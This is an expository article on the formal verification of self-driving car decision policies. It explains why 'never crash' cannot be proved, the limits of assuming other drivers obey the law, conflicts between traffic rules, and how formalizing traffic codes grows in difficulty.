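# Formal verification of self-driving policies and the limits of pass-or-fail correctness in traffic

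## Driving policies, specifications and why "never crash" cannot be proved

Formal verification of a driving policy is the attempt to prove mathematically that the decision-making part of a self-driving car meets a written standard in every situation that a traffic model allows. The methods come from computer science, where engineers used them to check digital circuits and programs, and researchers in control and robotics later adopted them. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) reviews their use in cars, which began with controllers that follow the vehicle ahead and now extends to formal versions of German rules on overtaking and motorway driving.

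Formal proof is attractive because it covers every case, including those no one has tested. If someone has proved that a circuit design adds correctly, it gives the right sum for every pair of numbers. A similar proof that a car will never crash would be desirable, but unlike the circuit, which only handles numbers, a car has to deal with other drivers, whom its designers do not control.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

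Engineers usually describe a self-driving car as three stages. *Sensing* turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the surroundings, including the positions of lanes, vehicles and people. The *driving policy* uses that picture to choose what the car should do, such as follow the car ahead, change lanes or wait. *Actuation* turns the choice into commands to the brakes, throttle and steering. This division follows *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The policy often has several layers. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a common arrangement in which one planner picks the route, another makes local decisions such as whether to enter an intersection,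 and a third works out the exact path.

Fraichard (2014), in *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?*, sorts the causes of crashes into hardware failures, software bugs, errors of perception and errors of reasoning. Fraichard (2017), a shorter article with the same title, gives two real examples. In May 2016 an error of perception led to a driver's death when the car's camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. In February of the same year a self-driving vehicle was responsible for a crash for the first time, because it had made a wrong decision.

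The car industry has a mature way of dealing with broken parts and faulty code. The ISO 26262 standard sets targets for how rarely hardware may fail and prescribes how engineers should write and test software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this *functional safety* and distinguish it from *nominal safety*, which is whether the car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software work as built. A car with excellent functional safety can still crash because it makes bad decisions.

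A car can also drive badly when no single part is at fault. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle that had to make a tight turn into traffic while facing a concrete barrier. The planner chose a sharp turn, but the steering controller limited how fast it steered the wheels at low speed, to protect the mechanism, so the car strayed from the planned path and headed for the barrier. A safety system then slowed the car, which tightened the steering limit further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of the intersection. Each component worked as it should, and analysis traced the problem to an unlucky choice of parameters.

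Verification of a driving policy deals with the car's decisions and usually assumes that its sensors are accurate and its brakes work. The negative result below is stronger because it holds even under these generous assumptions.

### Models, specifications and proof

A proof about a car needs a *model*, a mathematical description of how the car and its surroundings can behave. The simplest kind in Wongpiromsarn and colleagues' account is a transition system. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a list of the transitions each action can cause between states, the possible starting states, and labels that record which basic statements (such as "the light is green") are true in each state. A run through the system produces a sequence of labels, called a trace.

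Under this definition, the same action taken in the same state may lead to several different next states, which is how the model accounts for other people in traffic. For example, when the *ego vehicle* (engineers' term for the self-driving car under study) brakes, there is one next state in which the car behind has braked too and another in which it has not. The ego vehicle chooses the action but cannot control which of these states follows.

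The proof also needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the car must and must not do. A *binary specification* classifies each trace only as satisfying or violating it, regardless of how small the violation is. *Formal verification* means proving that every trace the model can produce satisfies the specification. If any trace violates it, the proof fails, and a good verification tool returns that trace as a counterexample.

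Researchers commonly write specifications in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. In linear temporal logic, the best-known version, □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". Mehdipour and colleagues give an example that takes one "always", one "if" and one "until": whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until she reaches the sidewalk.

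"No collision, ever" is shorter still. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write it as

□ ( FP(x, θ) ∩ Obs = ∅ )

Here x is the position of the ego vehicle's front bumper and θ is its heading. FP(x, θ) is the car's footprint, meaning the ground it covers, and Obs is the ground covered by all other vehicles and obstacles. The formula means that the two areas never share a point. Computer scientists call any formula requiring that something undesired never happens a safety specification, even when the undesired thing is harmless. "Never leave the lane" is a safety specification too, although a car that obeyed it could not change lanes to prepare for a left turn. Another type of formula requires that something good eventually happens. For instance, ◇(x = checkpoint) requires the car to eventually reach the checkpoint.

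The formula about collisions looks modest because it hides its most demanding part inside Obs. Where the other vehicles are depends on what their drivers do. Let I be the set of starting states in the model and E the set of all behaviours that the model permits to the other road users. Written out, a proof must establish that

for every starting state in I, for every behaviour in E, and for every time t ≥ 0: FP(x(t), θ(t)) ∩ Obs(t) = ∅

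So the proof has to cover every combination of actions that other road users might take, over an unlimited time. Whether such a proof is possible, and how hard it is, depends almost entirely on what E includes.

Testing a car on the road or in simulation covers a finite number of situations and gives evidence about those and similar ones. A proof covers every situation in the model, including ones nobody thought to test, but it doesn't cover situations outside the model.

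### The car that is boxed in

A collision can become unavoidable before a car touches anything. Fraichard gives the example of a car a few metres from a wall and travelling towards it very fast. He calls this an *inevitable collision state*, meaning that the vehicle will eventually collide with something whatever trajectory it follows. To avoid collisions, a policy must also stay out of these states, which requires reasoning about the future.

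Fraichard works this out for a robot standing in a trash compactor. Suppose the moving plate will arrive in ten seconds and the robot needs two seconds to reach the nearest exit. The robot must start moving within eight seconds; after that, it can't avoid being hit, even though it is still undamaged. If a second plate follows the first, slightly to one side, there are also states from which the robot could escape either plate alone but not both. A vehicle that checks hazards one at a time can therefore enter a state where a collision is unavoidable without detecting it.

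The robot in the compactor knows how the plates will move, and any calculation of whether it can avoid a collision depends on such knowledge. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the boundary between states from which a robot can still avoid a collision and states from which it cannot holds for specified dynamics, actuation limits, obstacle shapes and assumptions about disturbances. In traffic, the problem is the assumption about what the obstacles will do.

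Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action *absolutely safe* if no accident can follow it at any future time. They show that a car surrounded by traffic has no such action if other drivers may do anything their cars physically can. Suppose the ego vehicle is in a middle lane of a highway, with one car ahead, one behind and one on each side. If it holds its speed, the car on the left can swerve into it. If it brakes, the car behind can fail to brake and hit it. If it accelerates, the car ahead can brake hard, and if it steers to either side, it moves towards a car in the next lane. The margins are also small, since a car two metres to the side that accelerates sideways at three metres per second squared closes the gap in about 1.2 seconds.

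In such positions, the ego vehicle cannot rule out a crash by its own choices. This does not imply that a crash is likely, since drivers spend hours in this situation and get home. But a proof that the car never crashes must hold for every behaviour in E. If E is unrestricted, the claim is false rather than just hard to prove, because the swerving neighbour is a counterexample.

The policy cannot simply keep out of such positions, because other cars can close in around it at any time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that every highway with more than two lanes leads to this situation, and that forbidding it would mean staying in the parking lot. Koschi (2021) gives a simpler example in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, in which a single car runs into the back of the ego vehicle. He adds that if oncoming drivers may do anything,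 then even meeting a car on a two-lane road is unsafe, since it could cross into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment. Even a parked car can be hit, and a car that stays parked forever violates the other formula, which requires it to reach its destination.

Fraichard reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Every other vehicle can be assigned a *reachable set*, all the positions and speeds it could have at a given time under stated limits on its motion. A trajectory that never touches any of these sets is safe whatever the other vehicles do within those limits. But the sets grow with time. Within a few seconds they cover neighbouring lanes, and eventually they cover the whole road, so that every state of the ego vehicle counts as an inevitable collision state and no safe trajectory can be found. Replacing the sets with probabilities avoids this problem and lets the car minimise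 the risk of a collision, but nobody can then prove that no collision will occur.

That leaves two ways out. Either the proof claims less, or it assumes something about the other drivers.

Fraichard favours claiming less, under the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." His main example is *passive safety*, the guarantee that if a collision takes place, the ego vehicle is standing still at that moment. This is easier to prove because the reasoning can stop when the car does. Nobody has to predict the other vehicles for all time, only for as long as braking takes. The guarantee also has a pleasant property: if everything that moves on the road observes it, there are no collisions at all. (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the model that Mobileye proposed in 2017, aims at a different reduced claim, namely that the car never causes a crash.)

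Passive safety suits slow robots better than cars. Koschi objects that it does not require the ego vehicle to stop in a way that lets others avoid hitting it. A car that halted abruptly in the fast lane would satisfy it. Other researchers have proposed a stricter version that also requires the car to leave others time to stop or steer clear.

At a highway speed of 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), a car that brakes at six metres per second squared needs five seconds to stop. The neighbour in the example above can reach it in little more than one second. So if other drivers may do anything, the boxed-in car cannot even guarantee that it will be stationary when somebody hits it. At highway speeds, a proof therefore needs both a weaker claim and assumptions that limit what other drivers do.

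### Assuming that the others obey the law

Traffic law supplies an obvious way to restrict E. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff, 2020) defines *legal safety* as the property that a self-driving car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. This definition narrows E from everything physically possible to everything lawful.

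Even if a car assumes that other drivers obey the law, it must allow for a good deal of unpleasant driving. Koschi's list includes emergency braking, full acceleration and rapid lane changes, but the car need not allow for someone driving through a town at 120 kilometres an hour. The boxed-in car is also no longer a counterexample, because the driver on the left may not swerve into an occupied lane and the driver behind must keep enough distance to stop. The car therefore has safe actions again, and a verification program can look for them.

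The cost becomes visible once the assumption is part of the formula:

(the others obey the traffic rules) → □ ( FP(x, θ) ∩ Obs = ∅ )

In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. The theorem assumes that other drivers obey the law, so when one runs a red light, the theorem remains true, but nothing follows from it about whether the ego vehicle gets hit. The proof doesn't cover any crash that begins with someone else breaking the law.

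One such crash happened at Sixth and Harrison streets in San Francisco on the evening of 19 January 2025 (San Francisco District Attorney, *Honolulu Man Charged with Vehicular Manslaughter in Connection to Fatal Collision*, 2025). SFist (2025) reported that a Tesla ran red lights at nearly 90 miles an hour and hit a Lexus waiting at a red light, setting off a chain reaction among the stopped cars. One of them was an empty driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Waymo. A Waymo spokesperson told NBC Bay Area that the car was stopped in a line of traffic when the speeding car hit another vehicle, which then hit the Waymo car from behind. The crash killed a passenger in another of the cars, and a dog. The fire department counted seven people injured.

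Bigad Shaban, a reporter for the same station, found from federal records that this was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with no one in the driver's seat. He noted that nobody was blaming the Waymo. Prosecutors charged the driver of the Tesla with felony vehicular manslaughter, reckless driving and hit and run, and in September 2025 he pleaded not guilty to all charges. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Driver Charged with Manslaughter in Deadly SF Crash* (2025) reports the driver's claim that the Tesla accelerated on its own.

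Whether the driver or the Tesla was to blame is a question for a court, and the answer doesn't affect the formal analysis. A car came through red lights at nearly 90 miles an hour, and no model of lawful traffic includes that behaviour. The crash violated "no collision, ever" because another vehicle touched the Waymo's footprint, but the Waymo still satisfied passive safety because it was at rest. If the Waymo had come with a proof of legal safety, the crash would not have invalidated it.

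A better policy could probably have done little for a car standing in that queue. But suppose that a driver drifts across the centre line and the ego vehicle has room to move over. The proof does not cover this crash, because it would begin with a breach of the rules, yet the car could have prevented it. Several British academics raised this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, a set of comments on the paper by Pek and his co-authors. Ron Chrisley, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, argued that a system built on how people actually behave might prevent collisions that a system built on lawful behaviour would not. John McDermid, who directs a research programme on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, doubted that the public would accept the defence "I stuck to my trajectory, it was his fault".

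In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff partly address this problem by adjusting their prediction when a particular road user misbehaves. Once the car detects that someone has broken a rule, it stops relying on that person to follow it. This must help with habitual speeders and pedestrians who are already in the road. It helps less with a driver who swerves without warning, because the first sign of misbehaviour may come too late to avoid a collision. Pek and Althoff also see an advantage in assuming that others follow the rules, because if a collision does occur, one can argue verifiably that someone else broke them. That argument is useful in court, but it doesn't guarantee that passengers will be unhurt.

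Designers also cannot drop the assumption wherever it seems doubtful, because every behaviour they add to E takes away some of the ego vehicle's freedom, and enough additions would again leave it in the parking lot. The method in the paper by Pek and his co-authors already restricts the car in this way. It assumes that vehicles drive lawfully but allows pedestrians any movement they are physically capable of, according to Benjamin Heydecker, a professor of transport studies at University College London who commented on the paper for the Science Media Centre. The car will steer around a person walking on the pavement in case that person steps into the road, and Heydecker expected low speeds and stop-and-go driving as a result.

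Any proof about driving in mixed traffic depends on a chosen set of behaviours and a chosen standard of conduct, and someone has to specify both exactly. This is difficult for three reasons. Prohibitions can conflict, so that in some situations no available action satisfies them all. The specification grows quickly with the number of rules, vehicles and places it has to cover. Other drivers can also cause crashes in which fault is a matter of judgement, but a binary specification allows only "satisfied" or "violated".

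## When traffic rules contradict each other

Most traffic rules forbid something, such as crossing a solid line, passing a red light or following too closely. Each of these *exclusion rules* is easy to obey on its own because it leaves the driver many other options, but several usually apply at once. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) write in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* that real driving often involves rules that a car cannot satisfy simultaneously.

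### What counts as a conflict

Suppose that the ego vehicle is in a state s and can choose from a set of actions, such as braking, holding its speed or moving left. Each rule permits some of these actions and forbids the rest. Write A₁(s) for the actions that rule 1 permits in that state, A₂(s) for those that rule 2 permits, and so on. A car that has to obey n rules can choose only from the actions that all of them permit:

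A₁(s) ∩ A₂(s) ∩ … ∩ Aₙ(s)

A *rule conflict* is a reachable state in which no action satisfies every rule. The state must be reachable because a contradiction does no harm in a state the car can never enter. The definition covers all the rules together because three rules can conflict even if any two of them are compatible. Suppose one rule permits only braking or moving left, another permits only braking or moving right, and a third permits only moving left or right. Any two of these rules have one permitted action in common, but no action satisfies all three.

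Some planners compute this set directly. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a planner that uses a language model to make driving decisions. The planner joins all its formalised traffic rules with "and" and attaches them to each action before checking that action. In a conflict state, every action would fail the check.

Some traffic rules, such as "keep to the left lane" and "keep to the right lane", contradict each other wherever both apply. More often, rules conflict only in some states. A vehicle can satisfy both a minimum speed and a minimum distance to the car ahead on an empty motorway, but not behind a slow lorry when the other lane is full. Other conflicts arise only because another road user has broken a rule. For instance, if someone is driving on the wrong side of the road, the ego vehicle may have to cross a solid line to avoid a crash.

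A proof of legal safety assumes that other road users obey the law. It may therefore show that the rules are consistent within its model, but it misses any conflict between them that begins when someone else breaks the law.

### A badly parked car in Singapore

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues take an example from two official driving handbooks in Singapore. Item 221 of one suggests leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, while item 52 of the other prohibits crossing a solid double white line. These rules can conflict when the ego vehicle comes up behind a vehicle parked improperly in a lane beside such a line.

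The rules conflict at plausible widths. Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide, each car is 2 metres wide including its mirrors, and the parked car is right against the kerb.

Space left beside the parked car: 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5 metres

Space needed to pass with the gap: 1.0 + 2.0 = 3.0 metres

If the ego vehicle keeps the full one-metre gap from the parked car, it ends up 1.5 metres over the line. Even with no gap it would cross the line, because it is wider than the space beside the parked car. It can obey both rules only if the lane is at least 5 metres wide. In a lane between 4 and 5 metres wide, it can obey either rule but not both. At 4.5 metres, for example, it can stay inside the line and pass half a metre from the parked car, or keep the one-metre gap and cross the line by half a metre.

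A car can satisfy both Singapore rules by waiting, because a stationary car passes nothing and crosses no line. By the definition above, the two rules therefore conflict only when the specification also requires the car to get somewhere.

The conflict is hard to detect because the formula for reaching a destination, ◇(x = checkpoint), sets no deadline. The car can always wait another second without definitely failing, but if the parked car never moves, the trip never ends. The car has a permitted action in every state, yet no complete run satisfies all three rules. To find such a conflict, a program has to compare whole runs, or the designer has to set a time limit. With a limit of five minutes, for example, there is a last moment at which the car could still pass and arrive in time. At that moment, waiting breaks the time limit and passing breaks one of the handbook rules.

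Alves and Schwammberger (2022) raise the same worry in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* about defective traffic lights and about signs that a car cannot recognise because of graffiti or dirt. They note that the car might stop forever without a further rule or plan for these cases.

The Singapore case also starts with another driver's violation, since the car ahead should not be parked there. A model that assumes everyone parks lawfully would exclude this case, which would be a mistake because a van that breaks down in the same place creates the same obstruction without anyone having done wrong.

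### Lights, queues and junctions

Alves and Schwammberger give a red light with a green arrow for turning right as an example of rules that might conflict. One rule requires cars to stop at red, while the other allows them to turn right at red if there is enough space. This problem is milder than the one with the parked car because the arrow permits the turn but does not require it, so a car that stays where it is obeys both rules. However, if the rules are simply joined with "and", the car will never use the arrow and will hold up everyone behind it. The law intends the arrow to be an exception to the red-light rule, but the formula for the red light leaves that exception out.

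Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a sharper contradiction, which would result from a small and well-meant change to their safety model. The model requires a car to brake when it gets too close to the car ahead. Suppose that it also required a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. A car in the middle of a queue might then face these two limits on its acceleration a, in metres per second squared (the figures are only illustrative):

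a ≤ −4, because the car ahead is braking

a ≥ 1, because the car behind is closing in

No number satisfies both. Each rule works well when there are only two cars on the road, so a designer who tried them out on pairs of vehicles would find nothing wrong. To resolve the contradiction, a planner would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation. (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids the problem in this situation by setting only upper limits on the car's acceleration, so that the lowest limit satisfies them all.)

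The model in the same paper also produces a conflict that comes from geometry. It measures sideways movement relative to the centre line of a route, which works well as long as all the lanes have the same shape. At a junction, however, two routes of different shapes can overlap. Suppose the ego vehicle is where a main route and a side route overlap, with another car nearby on each. Responding properly to both cars would require it to continue straight along the main route and also keep to the centre of the side route, which leads in another direction, and no steering angle does both. This contradiction comes entirely from the way the engineers chose to describe position, since no traffic code requires a car to follow two roads at once. The engineers therefore have to fix it by changing that description.

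### What a contradiction does to a proof

A contradiction among a proof's assumptions can make the proof succeed when it should fail. Suppose the assumptions include both P, "the van brakes", and its opposite, not-P. From P it follows that "P or Q" is true, where Q can be any statement, such as "the ego vehicle never crashes". But not-P rules out P, so Q must be true. Every step is valid, and the same argument would also prove that "the ego vehicle always crashes".

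When traffic rules contradict each other, a proof of legal safety can omit a real traffic situation without any indication in the result. Suppose the formalised rules require a van, in some state, both to brake and to accelerate. Nothing the van can do in that state is lawful, so E, the set of behaviours that the proof has to cover, contains no way for traffic to continue from there. The theorem then holds for that state whatever the ego vehicle does, even if it drives into the van.

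A related problem arises when the ego vehicle's own rules contradict each other. A safety proof is a claim about every behaviour of the policy. If the policy has no behaviour in some state, the claim is *vacuously* true there, just as it is true that every car in an empty garage is electric. For example, if a planner discards every manoeuvre that would break a rule, its designers can prove that it never outputs an unlawful one. The proof holds even in a conflict state, where the planner discards every manoeuvre and outputs nothing.

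When the rules conflict and no plan satisfies them all, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour still covers about 14 metres in the next second. It may keep its last course, or an emergency routine may apply the brakes. Either way it breaks one of the rules, and which one depends on software that the proof did not cover.

To rule this out, engineers have to prove, alongside the safety claim, that every reachable state leaves the car at least one permitted action. Some conflicts can also be found without a separate proof through *synthesis*, in which a program constructs a policy from the specification instead of checking a finished one. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain that the program returns either a strategy that satisfies the specification or evidence that no such strategy exists, so it reports a failure if the rules conflict in a state that the policy cannot avoid.

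### Searching for conflicts

Alves and Schwammberger propose to look for conflicts with UPPAAL, a *model checker*, or program that systematically explores the states of a model. They begin with rules from the British Highway Code, such as rule 171, which requires drivers to stop behind the line at a junction with a stop sign and wait for a safe gap. They turn each rule into a flow chart and then into a *timed automaton*, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks that limit when each transition may happen. They plan to run the automata for several rules side by side and search the combined system for contradictions. They had not yet done this search in the 2022 paper, so it doesn't report how many conflicts there are.

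In *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts*, Becker (2024) carried out such a search with a constraint solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy every condition in a list or proves that there are none. Becker, of the German Aerospace Center, writes each rule as a chart with a triggering situation and a required consequence.

A program can miss conflicts between rules of this "if … then" form. "If it rains, keep left" and "if it rains, keep right" are both satisfied on a dry day, so a program that checks only whether both rules can be satisfied would report no conflict. Becker therefore requires the triggers of all the rules in a group to occur at the same time, and then checks whether the cars can also meet all the consequences.

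Exact calculations of how cars move would be too slow, so the method uses two approximations. The strict one allows only smooth paths that a real car could drive, with limits on steering and sideways acceleration. The loose one checks positions only at separate moments, so it also allows some motions that a real car could not make. The program reports a conflict only if the triggers can coincide under the strict approximation and the consequences cannot be met even under the loose one. The approximations can therefore make the program miss a real conflict, but they cannot make it report a false one.

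Becker's test used nine German motorway rules from *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020). Combining each rule with every possible selection of the other eight gives 9 × 2⁸ = 2,304 cases. The program settled most of them from earlier results and passed only 467 to the solver, which took about 80 seconds in total on an ordinary notebook computer.

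Three rules each conflicted with the other two. One allowed cars to use only the right-hand lane, so the other two, which covered changing lanes, could never apply. Becker traces the conflict between those two to his own translation. He had put the forbidden behaviour, overtaking on the right, into the trigger, and the exception for acceleration lanes into the consequence.

These seem to be faults in the formulas rather than in German law, which does let drivers change lanes. Becker's second experiment, on rules written by someone without training in formal specification, supports this reading, because the method was especially good at finding formalisation mistakes. The most common fault he reports is a sequence of traffic situations that would require a vehicle to teleport.

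The search can also miss conflicts. Becker would like to know whether anyone could build a car that satisfies all the rules, but that is too hard to answer, so he checks whether there is at least one course of events in which nobody violates them. If there is none, the rules definitely conflict. If there is one, they may still conflict in other situations. The Singapore rules, for example, would probably pass even though they clash on narrow streets, because the solver may choose the width of the lanes and could pick six metres.

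Translation errors deserve attention because language models have begun translating the rules. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to translate twenty rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. German courts had derived all twenty from a single road marking, the solid white line. The model got 75 per cent right when instructed to first spell out who must do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions, and 60 per cent or less with simpler prompts that relied on worked examples. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer ones may well do better.

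Errors in translating traffic law into formal logic can create conflicts that aren't in the law or hide real ones. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) tests a method for checking and repairing such translations on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code. It cites evidence that language models add assumptions absent from the legal text. This is especially dangerous in a proof, because if an added assumption contradicts any of the others, any conclusion can be proved, including a false one.

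Engineers do not find these faults easily either. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, the car-parts supplier. Thirty (73 per cent) rated it at least slightly hard to identify inconsistent formal specifications, and only four found it easy. Understanding the cause of the inconsistency was no easier, and seven of the eleven who called themselves experts found that hard too. One engineer remarked that anyone can see that x < 10 contradicts x > 20. A contradiction is much harder to see if one of the conditions is about y and a third condition elsewhere links y to x.

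These answers are opinions, but the same researchers also tested 13 engineers who knew formal methods. The engineers first studied a model checker's raw output for an airbag system with inconsistent specifications. Four of the 13 identified all the inconsistent specifications, although the researchers had highlighted them in the output. The engineers then studied a power-steering system with the help of a program's plain-language explanation of the fault, and nine succeeded.

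There was no control group, so part of the improvement may come from practice. But the second task should have been harder, because the power-steering system was the more complicated of the two. The specifications described car components, not traffic rules, so it is uncertain how far the result carries over. Still, the result gives little reason to trust a manual review of a traffic code, which has more rules and vaguer wording.

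### Exceptions and rules that override others

Many apparent contradictions in traffic law are exceptions that the law states somewhere else. The simplest repair is to write the exception into the rule. Among the example rules in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) are two about turning right at a light, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

□ ( want-right-turn ∧ no-right-on-red → stop U green )

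□ ( want-right-turn ∧ ¬no-right-on-red → stop U ((red ∧ clear-ahead) ∨ green) )

Where drivers may not turn on red, the car has to wait until the light is green. Elsewhere it has to wait until the light is green, or until it is red and the way is clear. The two rules never apply in the same place, so they can't clash, and any tool that handles temporal logic can work with them. But the rules are hard to maintain, because whoever adds an exception has to find and rewrite every rule it affects. After a few rounds, the formulas no longer resemble the statute, and a lawyer will struggle to check them against it.

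Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, keep closer to the legal text. They write rules of the Highway Code in a restricted form of English that a program converts into Prolog. Their version of rule 171 requires a vehicle to stop behind the line unless an exception applies. The exceptions, such as one for emergency vehicles, are written separately, so new ones can be added without changing the rule.

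Human drivers mount the pavement or edge past a red light to let an ambulance through. Sartor and Wyner concede that nobody can list every such exception in advance, so they add one that applies whenever the vehicle has its own justification. A separate program, acting as a police officer or judge, decides afterwards whether the vehicle deserves a penalty.

This is realistic about how people drive, but it leaves very little to prove. With the open-ended exception, the rule amounts to "stop, unless you have a reason not to", so a proof that a car satisfies it would not show whether the car stops at stop signs. The reasons that Sartor and Wyner discuss range from rushing a patient to hospital to merely being in a hurry. In their design, the car follows the safety-critical rules if it perceives another road user it might hit. That reduces the danger but makes compliance depend on what the car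 perceives, and they present this part of the design as a proof of concept.

*Defeasible logic* builds exceptions into the reasoning itself. In ordinary logic, the conclusion of a rule follows whenever its conditions hold. In defeasible logic it follows unless a stronger rule defeats it. The turning arrow then looks like this:

r₁: red light ⇒ do not proceed

r₂: red light, green arrow and enough space ⇒ turning right is permitted

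r₂ > r₁

The last line gives r₂ priority over r₁ because r₂ is more specific. Its conditions include the condition of r₁ and add others. When both rules apply, the logic drops r₁'s conclusion for right turns, which keeps the contradiction from spreading. Sartor and Wyner cite earlier research that applied a version of this logic, extended with obligations and permissions, to Queensland's overtaking rules.

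Conclusions in defeasible logic are provisional. In ordinary logic, a new assumption never invalidates a theorem, but in defeasible logic, a proof that the car stops at every red light holds only until somebody adds an exception, and then the engineers have to repeat it. The car also has to establish that no exception applies, which is difficult when it relies on cameras. Prolog treats an exception as absent if the program cannot derive it from the facts it has. Under this rule, a car that overlooks a green arrow waits too long, but one that overlooks a sign cancelling the arrow drives through a red light.

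Specificity also settles a conflict only when one rule is a special case of the other, as with the arrow. In Singapore, one rule is about parked vehicles and the other is about double white lines, so neither is a special case of the other. The same is true of the rules that conflict for the car in the middle of the queue. In these cases somebody has to decide which rule matters more, and Alves and Schwammberger expect that no single order of priority will suit every situation.

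## How the specification grows with rules, vehicles and places

Every exception, and every decision to rank one rule above another, makes a specification longer. Whether anyone could write a full specification for driving, and check a car against it, depends on how three things grow: the text of the formulas and definitions that engineers have to write, the combinations of roads, vehicles and movements in which those formulas have to hold, and the computation needed to check them. These grow at different rates, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

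### The text

Suppose a specification has twenty rules. An engineer could check all 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs by hand, but some conflicts involve three or more rules at once. Each rule is either in a given subset or out of it, so 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets might need an exception. A twenty-first rule would add twenty pairs and double the number of subsets.

A missing exception could be in any of the million subsets, but far fewer exceptions need to be written. If each of the twenty rules had six exceptions, the specification would gain 120 clauses. A program can also skip many of the subsets, as Becker's search did, because adding a rule to a set that already conflicts doesn't remove the conflict.

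Some gaps are in the law itself. German law gives traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway the right of way. It also has a zip rule, which requires cars to merge alternately where a lane ends. Esterle and colleagues point out that the two rules contradict each other because the code does not make the zip rule an exception to the right of way. The exception would take only one line, but someone had to read both rules together to notice that it was missing.

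### From "overtake on the left" to a formula

Under the German road traffic regulations (StVO), drivers may overtake only on the left. To make this rule checkable by a program, Esterle and colleagues split it into a premise, which states when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which states what the car must then do. They collected the exceptions from elsewhere in the StVO and added the negation of each to the premise.

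The verb caused the first difficulty, because the StVO doesn't define overtaking. Earlier researchers had taken it to mean changing lane, passing a vehicle and moving back. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, however, had decided in 1968 that passing is already overtaking. The rule therefore became a ban on passing on the right, with these exceptions:

- Vehicles in a lane that diverges from the main carriageway may go faster than the traffic they are leaving.
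- Vehicles in an acceleration lane may go faster than the main carriageway, on motorways and other roads outside towns.
- Vehicles in a deceleration lane may pass slow or stationary traffic at a "moderate speed".
- In built-up areas with several marked lanes, traffic on the right may go faster, but not on motorways.
- In dense traffic, the lanes on the right may go faster.
- Drivers may pass slow or stationary queues on the right.

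Esterle and colleagues treat the last two as a single exception for dense traffic. With the names of the terms written out, their formula is

□ ( ¬diverging-lane ∧ ¬acceleration-lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built-up ∨ motorway) → ¬( behind ∧ ○( behind U right U in-front ) ) )

The symbol ○ means "at the next moment". The part after the arrow forbids the sequence in which the ego vehicle is behind another car, then to its right, then in front of it. Without the brackets around "¬built-up ∨ motorway", the formula would ban passing on the right on every motorway, even in a traffic jam, because "and" conventionally binds more tightly than "or".

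A rule of a few words now depends on eight defined terms. The formula has no separate term for deceleration lanes, so it doesn't directly represent one of the statute's exceptions. Several terms come from a map, which Esterle and colleagues assume is available and correct. Others describe one car's position relative to another, and small changes to their definitions can alter the rule. In earlier work, the same researchers had defined "behind", "right" and "in front" differently. When they let these areas partly overlap, the formula's meaning changed from overtaking to passing.

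The law gives no numerical definition of "dense" traffic. In their tests, Esterle and colleagues counted traffic as dense when at least eight other vehicles were within 20 metres. On a two-lane carriageway, that puts nine cars on about 80 metres of lane, or roughly nine metres for each car, including its own length. Traffic that tightly packed is close to a standstill, and a court might well call much lighter traffic dense. With a looser threshold, some drivers counted as breaking the rule would have complied with it.

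### Vague words and local variants

Under the StVO's rule on following distance, a driver "must, as a rule" keep a sufficient distance to stop safely if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. In the formalisation by Esterle and colleagues, the rule's premise is always true, so the car must always keep a safe distance in front. The formalisation drops "as a rule" and replaces "sufficient" with a calculation based on the driver's reaction time and how hard each car can brake.

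These choices greatly affect the required gap. If two cars are travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, both can brake at eight metres per second squared, and the driver behind takes one second to react, the gap has to be about 28 metres. If the car behind can brake at only six metres per second squared, the gap has to be about 44 metres. The law gives neither figure, and Esterle and colleagues note that the strongest possible braking is not clearly defined and may change with the road surface.

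Courts sometimes supply a number where a traffic rule gives none. The StVO allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, which a German court has interpreted for lorries as at least 10 kilometres an hour faster. Esterle and colleagues applied the same threshold to cars because they had no other figure.

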